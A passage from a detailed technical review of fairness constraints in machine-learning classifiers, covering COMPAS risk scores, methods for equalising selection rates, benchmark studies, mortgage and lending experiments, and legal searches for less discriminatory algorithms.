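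The article is inconsistent about which label counts as positive, and this changes what these numbers mean. The methods section defines "positive" as high risk. Under that definition, the constraint would have led the model to flag far more harmless people as dangerous. The conclusion uses the opposite definition, so a false positive there is a high-risk person whom the model labels low risk.

The counts in the appendix settle the matter. If positive meant high risk, 58% of the black people and 71% of the others would have had a new arrest. If positive means low risk, the rates are 42% and 29%, close to the 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants in Barenstein's corrected data. So the false positives must be people who had a new arrest after the model labelled them low risk. With the labels in plain words, the results are:

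| | Most accurate model | Model with nearly equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black people labelled high risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Others labelled high risk | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| People with a new arrest whom the model labelled low risk | 231 | 421 |
| People with no new arrest whom the model labelled high risk | 90 | 3 |
| Share of labels that were correct | 74% | 66% |

The second model achieved nearly equal rates by labelling almost nobody high risk. It was hardly more accurate than labelling everyone low risk, which would have been right 65% of the time.

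This makes the comparison very different from the one in the 2017 study, in which Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detentions constant and changed only who was detained. If a court had jailed everyone labelled high risk in this experiment, its detentions would have fallen from 300 to 23. It would have released 190 more people who went on to a new arrest, but the equal-rates requirement accounts for at most three of them. Of the 23 people labelled high risk, 20 had a new arrest, so another rule that detained 23 people could have caught at most three more. The other 187 would have been released because the court detained far fewer people.

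A court might still prefer the second model. It prevents 190 fewer reoffences but detains 277 fewer people, which is a net gain in immediate utility if one detention does more than 0.69 times as much harm as one reoffence. Many of those offences were not violent, so that isn't an extreme view. But this is an argument for detaining fewer people, which a court could do by raising a single threshold.

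The experiment with equal error rates, which the article describes as giving equivalent results, has a milder form of the same problem. The number of people labelled high risk fell from 431 to 219.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main reply, which does not depend on these counts, is that some of the additional "errors" are not really errors, because a new arrest is not the same as a new crime and police arrest black people too readily. If the constraint corrects for no more than the bias in the arrest data, they write, it does not reduce public safety. This argument is logically sound, and it is more persuasive when the predicted outcome includes drug arrests. Their evidence includes survey data in which black people are about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offences.

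Cofone and Khern-am-nuai don't show that the correction is the right size, and they accept that it could be too large or too small. Bias against black people also can't explain why the model missed 47 more reoffenders who were not black. The argument has less force against the 2017 estimate, which counted only violent arrests. They maintain that those arrests are biased as well, but the police records that Fogliato and colleagues examined suggest the opposite for robbery and assault.

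## Benchmark experiments with classifiers trained or adjusted for equal rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues equalised detention rates by choosing thresholds for a model they had already trained. A developer can also equalise rates earlier, by altering the data before training or by changing the training procedure. Researchers usually compare these methods on benchmarks, public data sets that many papers use, and report how much accuracy each method loses.

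Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, point out that most methods require data on people's group membership. Some need it only for training, while others also need it for every new applicant.

| Method | When it acts | What it changes | Needs a new applicant's group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Before training | The attributes | Yes |
| Covariance limit | During training | The classifier's weights | No |
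| Reduction | During training | The labels and weights of past cases | No |
| Group thresholds | After training | The cut-off | Yes |

### Before training: repairing the attributes

Feldman and colleagues change people's attributes and leave the recorded outcomes alone. For each numerical attribute, such as income, the repair has three steps:

1. Find the person's percentile within their own group.
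2. Look up the value at that percentile in every group, and take the median of those values.
3. Replace the person's value with this median.

A value y in group g becomes F*⁻¹(F_g(y)), where F_g(y) is the share of group g with values at or below y, and F*⁻¹(u) is the median of the groups' values at percentile u.

Suppose the 90th percentile of income is $90,000 in group A and $70,000 in group B. The repair changes both to $80,000. Everyone keeps their rank within their group, but you can no longer tell from someone's income which group they are in. A developer can also repair the data partially, for example by moving each value halfway, to $85,000 and $75,000.

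Because the repair treats each attribute separately, it can miss differences in how attributes combine. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has heavy debts, so neither attribute needs repair. If the high earners have few debts in group A but heavy debts in group B, a classifier that approves people with high incomes and few debts would approve half of A and nobody in B.

In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues achieved higher accuracy than earlier methods at any given level of disparity. They think this is because a developer can train any strong classifier on repaired data. They also note that losing some accuracy may be desirable if that accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination.

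### During training: limiting a covariance

A linear classifier multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and approves the applicant if the total, θᵀx, is above zero. The points where the total is zero form the decision boundary, and an applicant's total is proportional to their distance from it. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise a loss L(θ), a smooth measure of error. Selection rates are hard to include in this minimisation because they jump whenever a change in the weights moves an applicant across the boundary.

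Zafar and colleagues, in *Fairness Constraints* (2017), therefore limit a smoother quantity:

minimise L(θ) subject to |(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ| ≤ m

Here zᵢ is 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, z̄ is B's share of the N people, and m is the tolerance. The sum is the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary. For common linear classifiers the problem remains convex, so standard software can solve it reliably. The finished classifier doesn't use z to make predictions.

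The covariance is only a proxy for the gap in selection rates. With two groups, it equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the difference between their average signed distances from the decision boundary. Suppose half of group A is at +1 and half at −1, while three-quarters of group B is at +1 and a quarter at −3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the classifier selects 50% of A and 75% of B. A developer who uses the method still has to check the actual rates.

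This is the method that Lipton and colleagues tested on simulated hiring records, where it rewarded long hair.

### During training: putting a price on the gap

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, limit the selection rates themselves. Their method reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training problems with different weights. With two groups, it amounts to adding a penalty to the error rate:

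error rate + μ × (A's approval rate − B's approval rate)

The price μ affects individual decisions. If w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of the data, approving a member of A costs an extra μ/w_A, and approving a member of B saves μ/w_B. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, with μ at zero.
2. Measure the gap. Raise μ if B's approval rate is too low, and lower it if B's rate is too high.
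3. For each past borrower, calculate the new cost of approval and of refusal. The cheaper decision becomes the borrower's label, and the difference in cost becomes their weight.
4. Retrain the classifier with these labels and weights, and return to step 2.

With two equally large groups, A and B, and a fairness penalty of 0.1, a borrower from B who repaid has a weight of 1.2, and one from A has a weight of 0.8. The weights are reversed for borrowers who defaulted. If the penalty rises above 0.5, approving a defaulter from B gives a lower training loss than refusing them, and the algorithm changes that person's label to "approve".

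The final rule chooses at random among the classifiers trained along the way. In their COMPAS experiment, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used a simpler version that tries a grid of penalty weights. Neither version requires a particular overall selection rate, which helps explain how their model could satisfy the constraint by labelling almost nobody high risk.

*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) uses a similar cycle to enforce exactly equal rates. After each training step, the method adjusts the weight on each group's constraint in proportion to the difference between that group's rate and the overall rate. It replaces the yes-or-no decision with a steep, smooth curve so that training can handle it. On ten random splits of the COMPAS data, requiring exact equality produced about as small a gap in rates as allowing a tolerance of 0.0001, while a tolerance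 of 0.01 left a noticeably larger gap.

Other experiments set the rate of positive predictions in advance. Requiring a rate of 50% in every group gave the same accuracy as requiring equal rates but letting the algorithm choose the level. Requiring 10% or 90% produced classifiers that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

### After training: moving the thresholds

Group thresholds are the best way to equalise selection rates if the risk estimates are accurate, and they require only a fitted score. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, describe the steps of one such method, FairBayes, which Zeng and colleagues developed:

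1. Train a model to estimate the probability of a positive outcome.
2. Measure the gap in selection rates with a threshold of 50% for both groups. If it is within the tolerance, stop.
3. Otherwise, move the two thresholds away from 50% in opposite directions, further for the smaller group, and search for the smallest shift that brings the gap within the tolerance.

These are the optimal thresholds given earlier, with c at 0.5. A binary search, which halves the range of possible shifts each time, needs about twenty checks for a million records. A lender can therefore change the tolerance without retraining the model, which the covariance limit and the reduction generally require.

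The lender needs data on each applicant's group, which it may not have. Lin and Booth propose a method for when even the training data lack this information. They sort people into hidden classes according to their other attributes, and remove from each attribute the part that these classes predict. They then train a classifier with a penalty for predictions that depend on the estimated class. However, these classes may not match the groups that the lender wants to protect.

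### Comparisons before 2025

Early comparisons of these methods were hard to interpret. Friedler and colleagues found in 2019 that results depended on how researchers happened to divide the data into training and test sets. Chen and colleagues compared seventeen methods in 2023, but on only five data sets, including Adult, COMPAS and the German credit records.

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2024) evaluated thousands of models on several data sets. Their fairness criterion was equal error rates (the same true positive rate and false positive rate in every group), not equal selection rates. No method they could test had a better combination of accuracy and fairness than an accurate unconstrained model whose decision thresholds were adjusted separately for each group.

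Cruz and Hardt attribute many contrary reports to two mistakes. Researchers had compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could seem better at fairness because its model was more accurate. They had also compared methods that allowed different amounts of disparity. Cruz and Hardt corrected for both by "unprocessing" each constrained model, which means choosing new thresholds for it without a fairness requirement and measuring its resulting accuracy.

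Sakata and Fukuchi cite a 2017 proof by Woodworth and colleagues that adjusting a finished classifier can't always achieve the best accuracy under equal error rates. For equal selection rates, the main danger is a poor risk model, since no choice of threshold can correct scores that rank people in the wrong order.

### Equal rates alone, and with other criteria

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, measured the utility lost by requiring equal selection rates, alone and in combination with other criteria. They used COMPAS, with two groups, and ACSIncome, a set of US census survey records with five groups. In each of 50 repetitions, they trained a neural network on 30% of the data set, used 35% to adjust its decisions, and tested the adjusted classifier on the rest.

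The combined rule had to keep the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) each within five percentage points. For equal selection rates alone, the experiments used Xian and Zhao's method.

| Data and constraint | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 68% | 28 points | 7 points |
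| COMPAS, selection rates only | 67% | 6 points | 15 points |
| COMPAS, all four | 61% | 5 points | 7 points |
| ACSIncome, none | 79% | 25 points | 23 points |
| ACSIncome, selection rates only | 78% | 6 points | 35 points |
| ACSIncome, all four | 69% | 5 points | 7 points |

Making selection rates nearly equal lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on both data sets. It also increased the difference between groups in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

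Classifiers that satisfied all four criteria scored seven to ten points lower. Suppose two groups have base rates of 40% and 60%, and a classifier selects 30% of each with a precision of 80%. It then correctly selects 24% of each group, which is 60% of the first group's positives but only 40% of the second's. Because the base rates differ, equal selection rates and equal precision make the true positive rates unequal. A less accurate classifier can reduce all the gaps at once.

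Jiang and Dobriban look for the least damaging way to do this. For each group, they plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. A classifier that randomises between thresholds can also reach the points in between. If b is the group's base rate, its selection rate is

b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate

This is a weighted sum, so a standard optimiser can find the most accurate points with nearly equal selection rates. Precision is a ratio, so they solve the problem separately for each target precision in a grid. To reach the chosen points, they set group thresholds and then randomly change about 6% of the decisions on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. On the test data, their rules come within about a point of the best possible adjustment of the same scores, so nearly all the loss comes from the criteria themselves.

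Sakata and Fukuchi tried to improve the trade-off between accuracy and equal rates while keeping it adjustable after training. When a lender loosens the constraint, it regains the most accuracy from people whose scores are close to the thresholds for exactly equal rates, because those thresholds are the furthest from 50%. They therefore trained a network to re-encode the attributes so that more scores fall near those thresholds.

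They compared the method with FairBayes on Adult, COMPAS and two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. Their main measure, hypervolume, is higher when accuracy is high and gaps are small across ten settings of the tolerance. The new method scored higher than FairBayes on all four data sets, but the difference was clear only on CelebA, where it scored 0.82 against 0.73. On Adult it scored 0.80 against 0.79, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 between runs. A rival method that needs retraining for every setting scored higher than the new method on UTKFace and COMPAS.

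### A lending gap that closed the wrong way

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group thresholds in eight evaluations, in areas including lending, healthcare and education. Two evaluations used the same law school records. Narla chose the thresholds with ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source package Fairlearn.

Narla trained models to predict default among borrowers at Lending Club, an online lender, and grouped the borrowers into four income bands. Without a constraint, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest band as for the highest, although the lowest band's actual default rate was only 1.4 times as high. With the constraint, the ratio of predicted rates was 0.97, which is close to equal.

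The model's predicted default rate rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income band, twice the actual default rate of 20%, so the model hadn't become more lenient towards poorer borrowers. If a lender refused everyone the model flagged, it would turn away about 40 of every 100 borrowers, and at least 20 of those would have repaid. The largest difference between bands, already small at 2.4 percentage points, fell to 1.8.

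The equal-rates requirement probably caused little of this increase. The original model predicted default when the risk was above 50%, which is rare. ThresholdOptimizer was set to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on defaulters and the accuracy on repayers. With a default rate of 20%, flagging a borrower with risk r improves balanced accuracy if

r / 0.2 > (1 − r) / 0.8

which means whenever r is above 20%. The threshold would therefore have fallen from 50% to about 20% even with no fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges that the study changed the objective and the constraint together, and that separating them would take another baseline.

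Narla's accuracy figures have the same problem. On the law school data, the constraint reduced the racial gap from about 33 points to 1. Two of the three models lost 15 or 16 points of accuracy, while the third, a random forest, lost only one. Part of the larger losses may come from the new objective, so they are not a good estimate of how much equalizing rates reduces accuracy.

The constraint also looked less effective than it was because Narla's main measure compares the highest and lowest group rates, however small the groups are, and the COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the gap by this measure grew from 55 points to 71, but among groups with at least 30 people it fell from 39 to 19.

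Narla also chose the thresholds on the same records used to train the models. A random forest can almost memorise its training data, so its scores there don't reliably indicate how it will score new people. On a small set of school records, the constraint seemed to widen the gap between boys and girls from 24 points to 36. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate records, the gap fell to less than one point.

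### The mortgage study

Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, applied the reduction method to US mortgage applications from 2019. They trained a model on past applications to predict whether the lender approved each one, then required equal approval rates for black applicants and everyone else. The test data contained 572,326 applications.

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
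|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, black applicants | 10.7% | 28.4% |
| Approval rate, other applicants | 28.1% | 29.8% |
| Accuracy | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy for black applicants | 92.6% | 77.9% |
| False positives | 4,551 | 21,039 |

The gap in approval rates fell from 17.4 points to 1.5, and accuracy fell by about three points. False positives rose by 362%, which Zou and Khern-am-nuai describe as a substantial cost to the lender.

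A false positive here is an application that the model approved but the lender had denied. The data don't record whether anybody repaid, and nobody can observe whether a denied applicant would have. The 16,488 additional false positives might therefore include both bad loans and good loans that lenders wrongly refused. Zou and Khern-am-nuai argue that the historical denials were biased against black applicants, so it is odd to count every departure from them as an error.

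Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a similar objection when they revisit the study, arguing that lenders should worry less about false positives if the outcome is racially skewed. They describe the model's target as similarity to people who repaid past loans, but the target was actually the lender's decision, which is even less informative about how much the constraint would reduce utility.

Under the constraint, approvals of black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and the total amount approved for them rose by about two-thirds. Zou and Khern-am-nuai also conclude that the constraint leaves black applicants worse off, because their average approved loan fell from $258,250 to $163,820. But the model only approves or denies applications and doesn't set loan sizes. The average fell because the constrained model approved more applications for smaller amounts.

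### What a point of accuracy is worth

A loss of one or two points of accuracy can correspond to a large increase in harm. In Broward County, the estimated 9% increase in violent crime came to roughly seven more arrests per 1,000 defendants. With the number of detentions fixed, the court would also detain about seven more people who would not have been arrested for violence. Together, these roughly 14 additional errors per 1,000 defendants would lower accuracy by only 1.4 points.

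Accuracy can also hide who gains and who loses. In the Lending Club example, a model that predicts default for 40% of borrowers is bad for the many who would have repaid, but it might increase the profit of a lender that breaks even on loans with a 20% risk of default.

Many benchmarks don't contain a real decision to evaluate. Adult and ACSIncome test whether a model can predict a person's income, but nobody gains or loses anything from the prediction. The Lending Club data include only loans that the company made, so they contain no outcomes for rejected applicants.

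Classifiers can also appear to equalise rates when they have not. Narla cites research by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' base rates. This appeared to achieve parity by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from an audit study, which typically compares employers' responses to matched applicants.

### Preference instead of parity

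Some of the cost comes from taking benefits away from the group that had more of them. In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017), Zafar and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. Each group must receive the beneficial outcome at least as often as it would under equal rates, but one group may receive it more often than another:

P(beneficial | g) under the new rule ≥ P(beneficial | g) under the equal-rates rule, for every group g

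They call this preferred impact, because a group that cares only about its own selection rate would either choose the new rule or be indifferent. A related condition, preferred treatment, requires that no group would do better under another group's classifier. The idea comes from the economics of fair division, where an allocation is "envy-free" if nobody would rather have someone else's share.

In the two-group detention example, a court that equalizes release rates releases half of each group and loses utility equivalent to ten crimes. Under preferred impact, the court can keep its original threshold of 0.5 for group A, releasing 62.5% of that group, and use a threshold of 0.6 for group B, releasing 50%. The loss falls to the equivalent of five crimes, and the court detains 700 people instead of 800. The release rates still differ by 12.5 percentage points.

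Zafar and colleagues illustrate the gain in accuracy with an artificial example of 300 men, 100 of them qualified, and 300 women, 200 of them qualified. One attribute predicts qualification for women and another for men.

| Rule | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, no constraint | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| One classifier, equal rates | 22% | 22% | 72% |
| Separate classifiers, preferred impact | 33% | 67% | 100% |

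Only part of the 28-point gain comes from giving up parity. Separate classifiers for each group could also satisfy equal rates, for example by selecting half of each group, and would be 83% accurate. So 11 points come from using separate classifiers, and the other 17 come from replacing parity with the weaker requirement. Zafar and colleagues also report higher accuracy under the weaker requirement than under parity on real data, including the COMPAS and Adult records.

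The preferred impact requirement depends on which equal-rates rule is the reference. The lender in the first example loses $100,000 whether it approves 50% of each group or 70%. Its original single threshold approves 70% of A and 50% of B, which already satisfies preferred impact at no cost if the reference is 50%. If the reference is 70%, the lender has to raise B's approval rate to 70% and lose the full $100,000.

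## Searches for equally accurate models with smaller disparities

Using group thresholds or constrained training to narrow a gap in selection rates usually reduces utility somewhat. A lender may be able to avoid that loss if its current model isn't the best one available. Developers can often train many models that are equally accurate overall but make different decisions about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. Some of these models will have smaller gaps than others.

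Much of the variation between models is due to chance. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a training run depends on random choices, such as which records it uses and in what order.

The lender in the first example earns the most, $750,000, by approving everyone whose risk is below 20%, which requires perfect risk estimates. Suppose it instead has two imperfect models, each of which wrongly refuses 100 applicants with a 10% risk. Model 1 makes these mistakes in group B, and Model 2 makes them in group A.

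| Model | Approval rates in A and B | Gap | Accuracy | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% and 40% | 30 points | 67.5% | $700,000 |
| Model 2 | 60% and 50% | 10 points | 67.5% | $700,000 |
| Perfect estimates | 70% and 50% | 20 points | 71.5% | $750,000 |

The lender narrows the gap by 20 points at no cost by switching from Model 1 to Model 2. A lender with perfect estimates can't narrow its gap for free. Its single threshold is already the most profitable rule, by the Corbett-Davies theorem, and each point it takes off the gap costs $5,000. The reduction is free here only because Model 1 makes avoidable mistakes. It also may not last. If the lender replaced Model 2 with perfect estimates, its profit would rise but the gap would widen again to 20 points.

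### What counts as a less discriminatory algorithm

A plaintiff can win the third step of a disparate impact claim by producing a model like Model 2. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have to look for such a model themselves, because a model is hardly "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.

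A court would then have to judge whether a proposed alternative really is as good. It might measure accuracy on the lender's past borrowers and the gap in approval rates on people who have applied since. (It can't easily measure accuracy on the newer applicants, whose loans may take years to repay.)

Laufer and colleagues show that this test isn't sufficient on its own. If no two applicants are identical, a program could memorise the past borrowers, approve exactly those who repaid, and approve every newer applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the past borrowers and show no disparity among the newer applicants, but it would be useless for lending. No court would accept such a program, but there is no sharp line between it and ordinary models, since a large neural network can also fit its training data perfectly.

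Developers normally test a model on data they have held back, to check how well it will perform on new applicants. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff may have seen all the data before proposing a model. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller disparity. For two models of the same type, measured performance is a reasonable guide to future performance. If a plaintiff proposes replacing a simple logistic regression with a complicated neural network, the court also has to consider whether the network will do as well on new applicants.

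Suppose two models look the same during development, and a lender picks one arbitrarily. After a year of applications, it turns out that the other would have had a smaller disparity. A plaintiff who could use the new data might win, even though the lender could not have known this when it chose. Laufer and colleagues would judge the lender's past conduct on the data it had at the time, but would use all the data to choose a model for the future.

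### How hard the search is

Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory algorithm exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This holds even if the lender knows everyone's true risk. The problem is hard because people with identical attributes must all get the same decision. Approving a block of identical people changes the lender's utility and the gap between groups by fixed amounts, so the lender has to find the right combination of blocks to approve. The proof uses the subset sum problem, in which one must pick numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. If the lender could randomise within a block, the problem would become a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

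Laufer and colleagues argue that a firm cannot use this result as an excuse for not searching if the law ignores trivial improvements, because an efficient method can get as close as desired to the smallest possible gap. Their method assumes that the firm knows the true risks, but a real lender has to estimate them from a limited number of past loans.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed an exact search for linear models. It uses integer programming, a technique for optimising yes-or-no choices, and either finds a linear model with a smaller disparity or proves that none exists for the given data and performance limits. The alternative must not refuse a larger share of the people who would repay, or approve a larger share of those who would default.

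These two conditions protect the lender better than a requirement of equal accuracy, which does not account for bad loans costing more than good ones earn. Gillis and colleagues found less discriminatory models in several consumer finance tasks. A proof that no such model exists does not rule out a random forest or another non-linear model that does better.

### Retraining at random

The simplest search is to train the same kind of model repeatedly. Laufer and colleagues did this 100 times in each trial, varying either the sample of training records or the random seed. They kept the model with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, then measured it on a separate test set. The figures below compare this model with the average of the 100 models. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

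| Data and model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | Training records | −4.5 points* | −0.011 |
| Adult, logistic regression | Training records | −1.7 points* | −0.019* |
| Adult, random forest | Training records | −1.0 points* | +0.012* |
| Adult, random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points* | +0.013* |
| German credit, all four searches | Both | −1.4 to +0.2 points | −0.006 to +0.003 |

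The random forests improved on both measures, but their gaps narrowed by a point or less. On the German credit data, a much smaller dataset with little disparity to begin with, Laufer and colleagues found no improvement they could distinguish from chance.

Picking the model with the smallest measured gap from many candidates also makes the reduction look larger than it is. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, which is roughly what 1,000 people in each group would give. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured gap will be about 5 points, and a firm that reported it would be claiming a reduction that didn't exist. Laufer and colleagues cite work by Black, Gillis and Hall, who called such problems "D-hacking" and warned that firms could manipulate the results if regulators let them report improvements on their training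 data. A separate test set, like the one in these experiments, guards against this as long as the firm uses it only once.

A firm that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory than the one it chose. On the Adult data, the chosen model had the smallest gap on the test set in only 30% to 73% of trials, depending on the method. On the German credit data, the figure was below 2%. Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing a firm for having rejected such a model.

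### When to stop

Sceptics worry that the search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues quote a financial services blog that complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". They offer a stopping rule:

1. Estimate c, the cost of training one more model, and b, the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The ratio γ = c/b is the smallest expected reduction that justifies another model.
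2. Train a model with a fixed random procedure, discard it if it isn't accurate enough for the business, and record the smallest gap so far, u.
3. After t models, stop if u × p(t) is below γ, where

p(t) = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here p(t) is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the best one so far. The rule multiplies it by u because a gap of u can't shrink by more than u. The developer also chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, one more model after the search stops would reduce the gap by no more than γ on average.

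Suppose that the smallest gap so far is 10 points and δ is 5%. After 61 models, p(t) is 11%, so the next model should reduce the gap by at most 1.1 points on average. If a model costs $100 to train and a one-point reduction is worth $1,000, γ is 0.1 points and the search stops after about 985 models.

The rule is conservative. Before any results are in, the chance that the 62nd model will be the best so far is one in 62, or 1.6%. The 11% limit is higher because it allows for an unlucky run and must hold whenever the developer stops. The rule also assumes that any improvement might eliminate the gap. A developer who assumes that better models are at least as rare as worse ones can halve the bound.

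Hays and colleagues tested the rule on the Adult data, employment records from Alabama, and mortgage applications from New York. They treated each data set as the whole population so that they knew the true gaps. They then repeatedly trained 5,000 models on samples of 3,000 records. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the most and least disparate models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. These models are the extremes of the 5,000, so a lender that started from a typical model would reduce its gap by less.

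After about 60 models, each new one typically reduced the gap by hundredths of a percentage point. Using the stopping rule generally meant training tens more models than would have been needed with full knowledge. The excess was larger for logistic regression and the mortgage data, and it also depends on γ. By the formula, a developer with a gap of 10 points would need more than 12,000 models to certify that the next one would reduce the gap by less than a hundredth of a point.

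Training that many models would have been cheap in this experiment, at about $0.00004 each. But lenders may have millions of records and thousands of attributes, which makes training more expensive and probably leaves less variation between models to exploit. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen training procedure, and a firm might do better with other attributes or another type of model.

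In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing types of model early in development. They call this approach relational because it compares each model with the available alternatives instead of an absolute standard. For five types of model, they used US mortgage applications from 2021 to plot the expected value of the loans each would approve against the share of Black applicants it would deny. A random forest without race as an input gave the highest value, but naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, denied Black applicants least often when it could use race.

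The plot shows the choice, but it doesn't establish that a lender can reduce disparities without reducing its profit, because Samad and colleagues assume that every approved loan was repaid and every denied applicant would have defaulted. Their "expected value" therefore depends on how well a model reproduces lenders' past decisions.

### Equal recall in public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that narrowing disparities caused almost no loss of accuracy in four settings. In each, a model chose who or what should get help or attention from a programme with limited capacity.

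| Setting | Selected by the model | Groups compared | p-value for change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail, for mental health outreach | White and non-white people | 0.84 |
| San Jose, California | Apartment buildings and similar housing, for safety inspections | Richer and poorer areas | 0.47 |
| El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students too old for their grade and others | 0.71 |
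| DonorsChoose, a US charity | 1,000 classroom projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer and richer schools | 0.83 |

They used group-specific thresholds to equalise recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. They set the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on the next. Before the adjustment, recall in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people, and the disparity among Salvadoran students was as high as 250%. The adjustment changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting, which for Johnson County is at most five of the 500 places. The small size of this change is better evidence than the p-values that the adjustment had little effect on precision, since a study with few time periods could easily miss a real difference.

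Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that reducing disparities lowered accuracy only slightly because the programmes could help few people. Such programmes set their cut-offs at high scores, where many people on both sides need help, so a small shift in the thresholds is enough to reduce the disparity. This fits the earlier result that narrowing a gap sacrifices little accuracy when many people are close to the cut-off. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where resources are less limited or where the model predicts much less accurately for one group.

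Groups with equal recall can still have different selection rates, because a group's selection rate is its base rate times recall, divided by precision. If 20% of one group and 10% of another need help, and recall and precision are 50% in both, the programme selects 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. The study therefore doesn't contradict the Broward County estimate, which concerned equal detention rates.

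Hays and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that firms can sometimes reduce discrimination without losing accuracy. The study supports that claim for group-specific thresholds, but not for a search among unadjusted models. In the initial Johnson County experiment, every such model had a significant disparity, and Rodolfa and colleagues concluded that choosing among them would not have been enough.

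### What lenders have found

One of the few public accounts of a search on a commercial model concerns Upstart, an online lending platform. Upstart's model uses information about applicants' education, which led the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and another advocacy group to raise concerns about discrimination. In 2020 the three organizations agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, low enough to trigger a search. The monitor found an alternative that would probably have been viable, but didn't recommend adopting that alternative because Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished.

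The two sides then disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative could lose. The monitor wanted to accept any model whose performance fell within the likely range of the current model's performance. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. Upstart's method detects differences better because both models are tested on the same borrowers, so much of the chance variation cancels out, but the differences it detects may be too small to matter. The monitor's alternative was almost indistinguishable from the current model at predicting default. However, Upstart also needs to predict early repayment, and it argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy.

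Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says that a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is common in the monitor's experience, because developers optimise the original model for the same measure they use to compare it with the alternatives. The monitor warns that lenders may rarely adopt a less discriminatory model if they insist on exactly equal performance.

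Upstart did improve its search with a new method, which its paper *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents as a way to increase fairness while still assessing credit risk accurately. A second model analyses the disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. The monitor did not validate this method. Upstart planned to use it against disparate impact only when the ratio of approval rates fell below 0.80, citing operational costs, and to use a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90.

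Other lenders' searches are mostly less extensive. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Most of those who described a search said their firms removed one attribute at a time and retrained the model. This can easily fail because the remaining attributes often carry much of the same information. A few firms trained thousands of models and chose the least discriminatory one within 1% or 2% of the original model's performance.

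Many firms would accept almost no loss in predictive performance to reduce disparities. One interviewee described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another asked why a lender that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it should reject a similar loss when it would reduce disparities.

Firms also restrict the information that a search needs. Many keep data on race from the people who build the models because they fear a disparate treatment claim. One firm lets modellers check disparities with an automated tool but limits the number of checks, because repeated checks might indirectly reveal applicants' race. Such a limit could rule out the kind of search that Hays and colleagues tested.

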